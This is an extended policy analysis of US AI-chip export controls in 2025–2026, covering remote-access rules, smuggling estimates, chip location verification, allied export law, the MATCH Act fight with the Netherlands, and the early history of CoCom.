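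The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have extended export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close partners would have had nearly free access to chips, and most other countries would have had quotas. BIS would also have controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies.

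In the same announcement, BIS made the unusually broad claim that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere, risked breaking American law, because Huawei had probably produced them in violation of the EAR. Snyder (2025), in *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, reads the guidance as effectively a worldwide prohibition. The warning can deter a company in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur that also wants Nvidia chips, but it has little force inside China.

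In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100 but more memory. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of that product's US sales, and the buyer must screen its remote users. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had objected that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and that Huawei had no plans for a chip to match it before late 2027.

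US permission to sell chips to China has not guaranteed their delivery. China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, and Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the effect of the looser rules on legal shipments was uncertain. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision, according to a House disclosure cited in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

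### The rule of November 2026

From 2023 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, even for delivery to a third country, but it could apparently still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and much of the new capacity served Chinese tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the rule meant to stop such rentals.

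Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of TPP. An H100 has 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. That is 95 standard servers, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million units a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

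The total combines access by all covered companies, and sites that share workloads count as one. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips in clusters large enough for advanced training amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. To keep all these chips under the threshold, Chinese companies would have to spread them over some 1,600 unconnected sites, which would be useless for training a large model. The threshold therefore looks low enough to make this kind of evasion impractical.

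Chip sellers must find out whom their customers serve, including who owns those customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use. Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat that works mainly on companies that need more chips.

The rule has two large gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites with Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video company that is probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts ByteDance's description of what it runs there, the rule might not cover a large part of the rented computing. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States,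 because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese firm could move its work to Virginia, but American officials could then legally cut off its access at any time, which they cannot do with a chip in Shenzhen.

BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports monthly. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American licensing system. BIS can make these threats without foreign consent, but it may need foreign help to find out what is happening inside the data centres.

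The foundry provisions address the problem that Huawei exposed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from January of that year, requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They could do this by attesting to the finished chip's characteristics. The new rule removes that option where the designer or its parent company is in China, in one of the five added countries or in certain others, so the designer itself generally needs approval or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot get authorised status either, which seems odd for a rule about China. Within days of the American notice, two foreign companies, TSMC and Samsung,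 had paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to ChinaTalk, which cites the Financial Times.

### Whether the statute allows it

BIS used to take a different view. It had advised that providing computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice and adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to cloud computing. Congress has not passed it. BIS presumably had some doubt that it already held this power, since it asked Congress for it.

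The legal defence of the rule is that it controls chips, not services. Export law has long allowed BIS to refuse a shipment because of what the buyer will do with it. The EAR also treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so an operator in Johor that turns a cluster over to a Chinese tenant "transfers" the chips even though nobody moves them. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already in place, where the only change may be who logs in.

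BIS also maintains that many of these rentals were never legal. It reads the 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" based in China as covering exports to a data centre where such a company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It now advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable, and BIS's earlier guidance supports this view. In May 2025, BIS described training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a red flag for prohibited military uses, which is far short of a general ban.

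The courts may never settle the question. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a data centre operator waiting for its next delivery has good reason to apply for a licence rather than sue.

### Smuggled and rented compute

Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The first started from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of that figure. Epoch AI then discounted for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scaled the result up, assuming that the public cases capture 10 to 80 percent of the traffic. This gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplied the number of dealers in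 China's grey market by their likely sales, and gave 700,000.

The two results are close enough to make the scale believable, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved cases, and they share some of the observed ones. The trend is clearer than the total, since the estimate triples from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Procurement records also show demand from Chinese buyers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that a research institute under China's industry ministry had awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s, a chip restricted since 2022, to a supplier that Nvidia had not authorised.

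The main estimate for rented chips comes from the Institute for Progress, which expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of an October report in the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying totals. The institute counted 1 million rented H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million in 2026, and forecast 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. The forecast came out before the November rule, so the 2027 figure is best read as the outcome BIS is trying to prevent.

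ChinaTalk's model similarly estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. In April ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third, so the result depends on the method. Rented chips matter more than their overall share suggests because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the chips China can use to train the most advanced models.

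These clusters are also easy to find. About 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three complexes in Johor. A small enforcement office would struggle to track thousands of smuggled servers, but it could watch these three sites.

ChinaTalk estimates how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. Each additional 10 percent of the rented pool that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. BIS would therefore have to stop roughly half of the pool to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can also learn from American models.

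### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The controls have had their clearest effect on manufacturing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, American and allied restrictions on equipment have left SMIC stuck at 7 nanometres. The paper's forecast deliberately favours Huawei by assuming that the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

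Other estimates for 2026 are in the same range. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress figures that put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. Yields, the share of chips on each wafer that work, are harder to establish because neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes them. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI processors had risen to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier.

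The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, seems to explain much of why the gap between models is so much narrower. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress calculation that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes around half of it. If that is right, chip controls act on only part of the gap. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a late November analysis, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to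 nine months.

The controls account for only part of the lead. American companies were ahead before 2022, and they spend far more. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the largest American cloud companies will make about $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion. Without controls, Chinese companies would have more and better chips, but they still couldn't match that spending.

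### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia through most of this period, has argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. Recent events give the argument some support. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, and Huawei has brought forward a later training chip by nine months. The newsletter AI Central attributes China's move towards self-reliance as much to Washington's policy reversals as to the controls themselves, because Chinese planners have learned that access to American chips can end and resume as US politics change. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that shortages of compute and capital had also pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient models.

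Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington was willing to sell, so selling more chips was unlikely to make China dependent on them. Leading Chinese developers nonetheless still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. His finding supports both sides, since it suggests that the controls do not fully cut off access to the chips and that Chinese developers still badly want them.

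*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, can be used to test the argument. It projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies in 2030, under two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Weak growth in Chinese chips | Strong growth in Chinese chips |
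|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales, and rentals through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If China's chip industry grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. Huang argues that the controls themselves cause the strong Chinese growth. But even if they caused all of it, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 5 to 1, the same as under open sales with weak Chinese production. On compute alone, his argument can therefore show at most that strict controls do no better than open sales by 2030. Two effects that the ratio leaves out may still decide which policy is better: Nvidia's lost revenue, and a Chinese industry that could sell chips to the rest of the world after 2030.

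The complaint that the controls leak is harder to answer. Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the Chinese developers, argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The record since 2022 gives reason for caution. Nvidia designed around the first rule, smuggling grew after the second, and Chinese companies then rented what they couldn't buy. Each measure made Chinese access more expensive and less certain but didn't end it. Rhodium thinks the most likely course is a muddle between its two policies, partly because the White House fears Chinese retaliation.

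### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check whether a chip is where the buyer promised without sending anyone to look. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take about 26 milliseconds. A congested network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can seem nearer only if someone has copied the key.

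The main technical weakness is that a smuggler could copy the key to a decoy device in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in China. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip, but officials would then know which buyer to visit. The method does not address rented compute, because a chip in Johor would pass the check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software for its newest chips and that customers could choose whether to install it, so smugglers would presumably leave it out.

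The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and would make exporters report any chip found in the wrong place. The November 2026 rule relies on customer checks and exporters' own reports. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

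## Acting with allies: who must agree, and what persuades them

The United States can stop a Taiwanese foundry from sending advanced chips to China without asking Taiwan's government. It has less control over the machines that would let China make such chips itself, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan build many of them and answer first to their own governments. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies concludes that Washington cannot slow China's progress substantially without the allies that produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Those allies lose sales when they agree to restrict exports, so the United States has to persuade or force them.

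### Backfill in numbers

A simplified example with illustrative figures shows how backfill works. Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 etching machines a year at $5 million each. American companies sell them 50, and companies in each of two allied countries, A and B, sell them 25. Any seller can double its sales to China within two years by expanding its plant.

| Who refuses to sell | Machines sold to China at first | Machines sold to China after two years |
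|---|---|---|
| United States only | 50 | 100 |
| United States and A | 25 | 50 |
| United States, A and B | 0 | 0, apart from what Chinese firms build |

If the United States acts alone, it halves China's supply for a while and then loses the benefit. Its companies give up $250 million a year, and after two years all of that goes to their competitors in A and B. If A joins, China still gets half of what it wants in the long run, and B can charge more because Chinese factories have no other foreign seller. The supply stops only if B joins too. B therefore has the most to gain by staying out and can demand the most in return for joining.

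The example fits the real markets for etching and deposition tools fairly well, because the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete there with Tokyo Electron. (Deposition adds thin layers of material to a wafer.) It fits lithography less well. No American company sells a machine that rivals ASML's, so the Dutch government can defeat a US control on lithography tools just by letting ASML keep selling as before.

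Chinese toolmakers can also fill gaps in supply. The broker Bernstein estimates that they hold more than 25 percent of China's tool market in 2026, up from less than 10 percent in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Even a complete allied embargo would now leave China with more of its tool supply than it would have five years ago.

### What allied law allows

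A government can restrict exports by listing goods, listing buyers, restricting what the goods are used for, or limiting what its own citizens do abroad. BIS uses all four methods, often against China as a whole. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared allied powers in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) and found that allied governments can generally list goods but have much narrower powers over buyers, uses and services.

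| Government | What it could withhold | Goods it can list | Buyers it can list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Any, for public security or human rights reasons | None, except through EU sanctions |
| Germany | Zeiss optics, which ASML's machines need | Any, to protect essential security interests | None, except through EU sanctions |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's tools, Nikon's lithography machines | Any whose export would endanger international peace and security | Those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
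| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Since 2024, apparently, items that a smaller group of states controls | Those under UN sanctions |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chips | Those on its own lists, with China-specific rules for 12 types of chip equipment | Those on its own entity list |

None of the five has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and companies have exploited that kind of gap before. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, such as hydrogen fluoride. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A toolmaker could in principle do the same, though a lithography plant would be much harder to move than a chemical one.

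The European Union can do little to close the gap. Its dual-use regulation lets member states list extra goods for public security reasons, but the EU cannot make them do so. Even where EU law requires a licence, a national government can approve every application. Sanctions can target a country or a company, but every member state has to agree to them. German officials told CSIS that they could restrict exports to one particular country only through sanctions, and Dutch ministers describe their policy as neutral between countries.

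Most allied control lists come from international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, the Western export-control body of the Cold War. Every Wassenaar member, including Russia, must agree before an item is added to the list, and the process can take three years. The Arrangement's founding document also rules out measures aimed at any one state. American officials have therefore had to seek agreements among a few governments at a time.

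South Korea's law long tied its export controls to multilateral lists. An amendment of August 2024 seems to let the trade ministry follow arrangements among fewer countries, but the ministry had not used this power for chip equipment when CSIS published its survey in March 2025. A separate law on industrial secrets requires companies to get permission before exporting any of 76 listed technologies. Taiwan also relies on laws outside export control. It screens chip investments in China and reviews some engineers' travel there, but this did not stop Taiwanese engineers from working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own entity list, which no ally had publicly done at the time of the CSIS survey.

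Weak laws only partly explain why the allies did not do more. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip equipment in 2023 under powers they already had, in Japan's case a 1949 trade act. Both could have acted earlier if their governments had wanted to.

### What moved The Hague and Tokyo

The Dutch restrictions began with a private warning. During Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, its most advanced type, to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the de minimis rule. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed and the machine never shipped, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X about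 a later dispute.

In an internal memo from October 2020, which CSIS quotes at some length, the Dutch defence ministry wrote that further exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important security partner. Because the memo was internal, it is better evidence of motive than a minister's speech, and it suggests that a shared view of the threat and reliance on American protection both mattered.

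After BIS issued its October 2022 export controls, the Biden administration asked the Netherlands and Japan for matching restrictions. American companies had already lost much of their Chinese business, and for several months Dutch and Japanese companies were free to take it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* judged at the time that the American move could have "backfired disastrously" over the longer term if they had taken that business. The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023 but never published its text, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding".

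Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted exports of its more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

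The allied rules were also looser than the American ones. They did not stop Dutch or Japanese engineers from helping advanced Chinese factories, named no specific buyers, and had no special restrictions on supplying China's own toolmakers. BIS generally presumed it would refuse a licence, while Japan reportedly did not.

Washington then combined pressure with a reward. In late 2023 it claimed the right to license exports of two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government adopted its own controls on them in September 2024, and licensing moved from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for security reasons. But the change also gave the Netherlands back a decision about its most important company, which probably made it easier to accept.

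BIS offered other countries a similar trade that month by creating a licence exemption for governments with matching controls on certain items, including quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools made abroad that contain any American chip. The rule counts a chip as American if it was made with American machines, which, as CSIS points out, covers effectively every chip. BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. A month later the Dutch and Japanese governments announced further controls of their own.

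Japan's motives are harder to separate. It relies on American forces for its defence, and its 2022 National Security Strategy called for stronger export controls. Its economy ministry wanted the country to be both indispensable and independent while the United States and China competed over technology. But about half of Japan's chip-equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China. That may be why Tokyo preferred case-by-case licensing to a ban and insisted that it was not targeting any particular country.

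### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea adopted no equivalent controls and got no exemption, so the December 2024 rule applied directly to South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory. In 2020 and 2021 SK Hynix and Samsung had committed more than $20 billion to factories in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Xi'an. In 2022 about 60 percent of the country's chip exports went to customers in China, although these included companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. Seoul also feared Chinese retaliation. There was a prospect of relief if the government adopted matching controls, but this coercion did not change its policy.

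Taiwan has the strongest reasons of any ally or partner to agree with Washington, because China claims the island and Taiwan depends on American weapons and the possibility of American help in a war. Yet TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because American law required it, and Taiwan's government took almost five more years to put Huawei on its own export control list. Having a common enemy seems to have made Taiwan willing to accept American controls without making it quick to write its own.

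In March 2024, according to press reports, American officials asked Germany to stop Zeiss from sending optical components to China, and Berlin was reluctant. But four months later, Germany added wafer-inspection and etching equipment to its national control list. German officials told CSIS that they did this to align with American rules. Berlin was also starting to accept part of the American assessment for its own reasons. It had long hoped that trade would moderate authoritarian governments, and it lost much of that confidence when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

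### Servicing and the MATCH Act

A lithography machine needs repairs, spare parts and software updates for as long as it runs. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. CSIS earlier reported an allegation that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence for this work. If the government did decline, its refusal cannot have covered all of ASML's servicing in those factories.

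Servicing has become more important because Chinese companies have bought so many machines. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from a Dutch technology news site, reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would take years to have its full effect, but if ASML's engineers stopped servicing the machines, yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months.

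Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would ban selling anyone in China immersion DUV machines, which project light through water to print finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill also names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Officials would have to presume denial of any licence to sell equipment to these companies' plants or to service equipment already there.

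The Senate version gives the administration 150 days to get allies to align their controls with American ones, with a possible extension of up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy had failed by then and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on the foreign machines itself. The House version allows 240 days. According to amuse on X, it also prevents officials from using a waiver to accept allied rules that are less effective in practice than the American ones.

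By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, and that he was the last leader whose approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, both chambers still had to vote, and the White House could still lobby for changes.

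The Dutch government wants to stop it, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters on 25 November during a visit to Beijing. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson had called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Germany and the EU have also objected.

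China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. The damage would also extend beyond AI, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and its factories cannot expand that output without new DUV machines.

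European politicians also complain of a double standard, because Washington wants ASML to stop selling machines but has let Nvidia sell chips. Two other bills in the defence package would weaken this complaint. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten limits on chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips.

Opponents of the MATCH Act in the United States argue that Trump can already deny licences, put pressure on allies and offer them concessions, and that Congress would be taking choices away from its own negotiator. ChinaTalk notes that the act would also prevent later administrations from dropping the controls on their own. That would reassure a Dutch minister who fears that Washington will reverse itself after ASML has given up the business, but it would also rule out some of the compromises that worked in 2024. Since the Dutch object mainly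 to American law reaching into their country, losing room to compromise probably matters more to The Hague than the reassurance.

Washington could enforce the act against ASML, which makes its machines' light sources in San Diego. But Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants depend on ASML's machines, so a threat to cripple the company would not be very credible. A servicing ban could also help Chinese engineers learn the technology. One pseudonymous lithography specialist expects the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart.

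### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the coalition on AI and chip supply chains that the Trump administration launched in December 2025, is a broader and gentler form of allied action. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June, including the Netherlands, Germany and the EU. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of the coalition, said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

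On 15 November 2026 ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign, and it is unclear whether the quarrel over the MATCH Act kept them away. Taiwan, which is not on the June list of members, did not sign either. Of the five governments whose legal powers are most relevant to chips, judging by CSIS's survey, only Japan and South Korea signed.

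In the declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full, the signatories call protecting "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" a shared endeavour. "Sensitive technologies" are those whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, energy systems and digital networks that AI supply chains need. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and the security of AI itself.

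The declaration does not oblige any signatory to refuse an export. It contains no list of goods, deadline or penalty, and it does not name China. The signatories endorse cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own rules. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, reported that the participants discussed what the groups might deliver in six months.

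The United States also offers allies little money. In June it committed $50 million to PaxPass, a scheme to speed trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama, according to ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. ASML's sales to China were roughly €10 billion in 2025. Faster customs clearance may be worth having, but it cannot compensate an ally for losing that market.

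Shared definitions could still become the basis for common controls if officials agreed in detail which machines and components to cover. The United States is now less well placed to lead those negotiations. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, and that people who negotiated earlier deals have left.

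### Access to American technology as an inducement

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes three strategies for exporting AI technology. Under a strategy of control, the United States keeps advanced chips at home and among close allies to make them harder for rivals to get. Under diffusion, it sells widely so that other countries build on American chips and models before China has enough of its own to offer. Under leverage, it makes sales conditional on concessions from the buyer, such as tighter security or fewer ties to Chinese suppliers.

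Pursuing all three at once is difficult. Leverage requires a believable threat to refuse sales, and a government weakens that threat if it promises to sell to almost everyone. Selling widely also puts more chips in places where smugglers can divert them. The AI Diffusion Rule, despite its name, mostly combined control with leverage, because it set quotas and offered better terms to buyers who accepted security conditions. Trump's July 2025 order promoting exports of complete American AI packages was closer to diffusion.

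The United Arab Emirates is the best example of American leverage. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the government, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. It agreed to remove the equipment and sold its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The American and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and that November the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

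G42 made its main concessions before it received most of the chips, while Washington could still withhold them. It has a reason to keep its promises because it will also want later generations of chips. That reason would be weaker if China could supply comparable chips in quantity, but Huawei is nowhere near doing so.

This inducement suits a country that wants computing power and has no large chip-equipment industry to protect. It is much less useful with the Netherlands, where the United States is asking a company to give up sales. It can also offend an ally that thinks it was already entitled to the chips. When the Diffusion Rule put quotas on some EU members but not others, two vice-presidents of the European Commission responded that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was no security risk.

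### Defence dependence and the pull of independence

Supporters of a hard line expect allies to follow eventually, because those allies depend on the United States for their defence. The United States used the same dependence to discourage allies from building nuclear weapons. The 2025 trade agreements give this view some support. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs than Trump had threatened. The EU accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports, said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones.

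Japan and South Korea, which both host large American forces, also signed the San Francisco Declaration a year later. These promises were easier to make because none of them required a government to stop a particular sale to China. Members of Congress wrote the MATCH Act because they thought allied controls still fell short.

The opposing claim is that tariffs and unpredictable rules are pushing allies towards suppliers of their own. Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* argues that extraterritorial rules alienate allies and lead companies to remove American components from their products. But BIS has made removal very difficult for toolmakers, because its December 2024 rule covers any machine with a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. They would need chips made entirely without American tools, which few factories could supply.

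Investment in alternatives to American technology has begun but has not yet brought much independence. In September 2025 ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral, the French AI developer that many European politicians see as their answer to OpenAI. Mistral still relies on Nvidia's chips. For the next few years, allied governments are more likely to show their frustration by refusing new controls than by leaving the American supply chain.

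The defence argument also has a weakness in Europe. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank that Freedom Bunker quotes, points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that the United States has appeared accommodating towards Moscow. A government that doubts American protection has less to lose by refusing an American request. Japan and Taiwan worry about China, so a request to restrict China's chip industry fits better with their security concerns.

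Between 2019 and January 2025, the Netherlands repeatedly tightened its export controls while American officials shared intelligence, negotiated in private and handed licensing decisions back to the Dutch. In 2026, facing a deadline in American law, the Dutch government is openly lobbying against further restrictions. The change in American methods may explain this, but the MATCH Act would also go further than earlier requests, ending most of ASML's remaining machine sales to China and much of its servicing work there. The Dutch might have resisted those restrictions under the earlier approach too.

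## Western export controls from the Cold War to the 1990s

For 44 years the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the communist bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. American officials faced the risk that allied companies would make the sales American companies gave up, as they do now with the Netherlands and Japan. But the United States had more to offer its allies then, and the Soviet Union was a far less important customer than China is today.

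### A club without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had no treaty or charter and, according to a CIA summary, no standing in international law. It eventually had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The governments wanted it informal. The Office of Technology Assessment reported to Congress in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that, according to West German officials, CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because ministers would then have to defend the embargo in public.

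The members had a military reason to take part. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons instead of matching Soviet numbers. That strategy worked only if the better technology stayed in the West.

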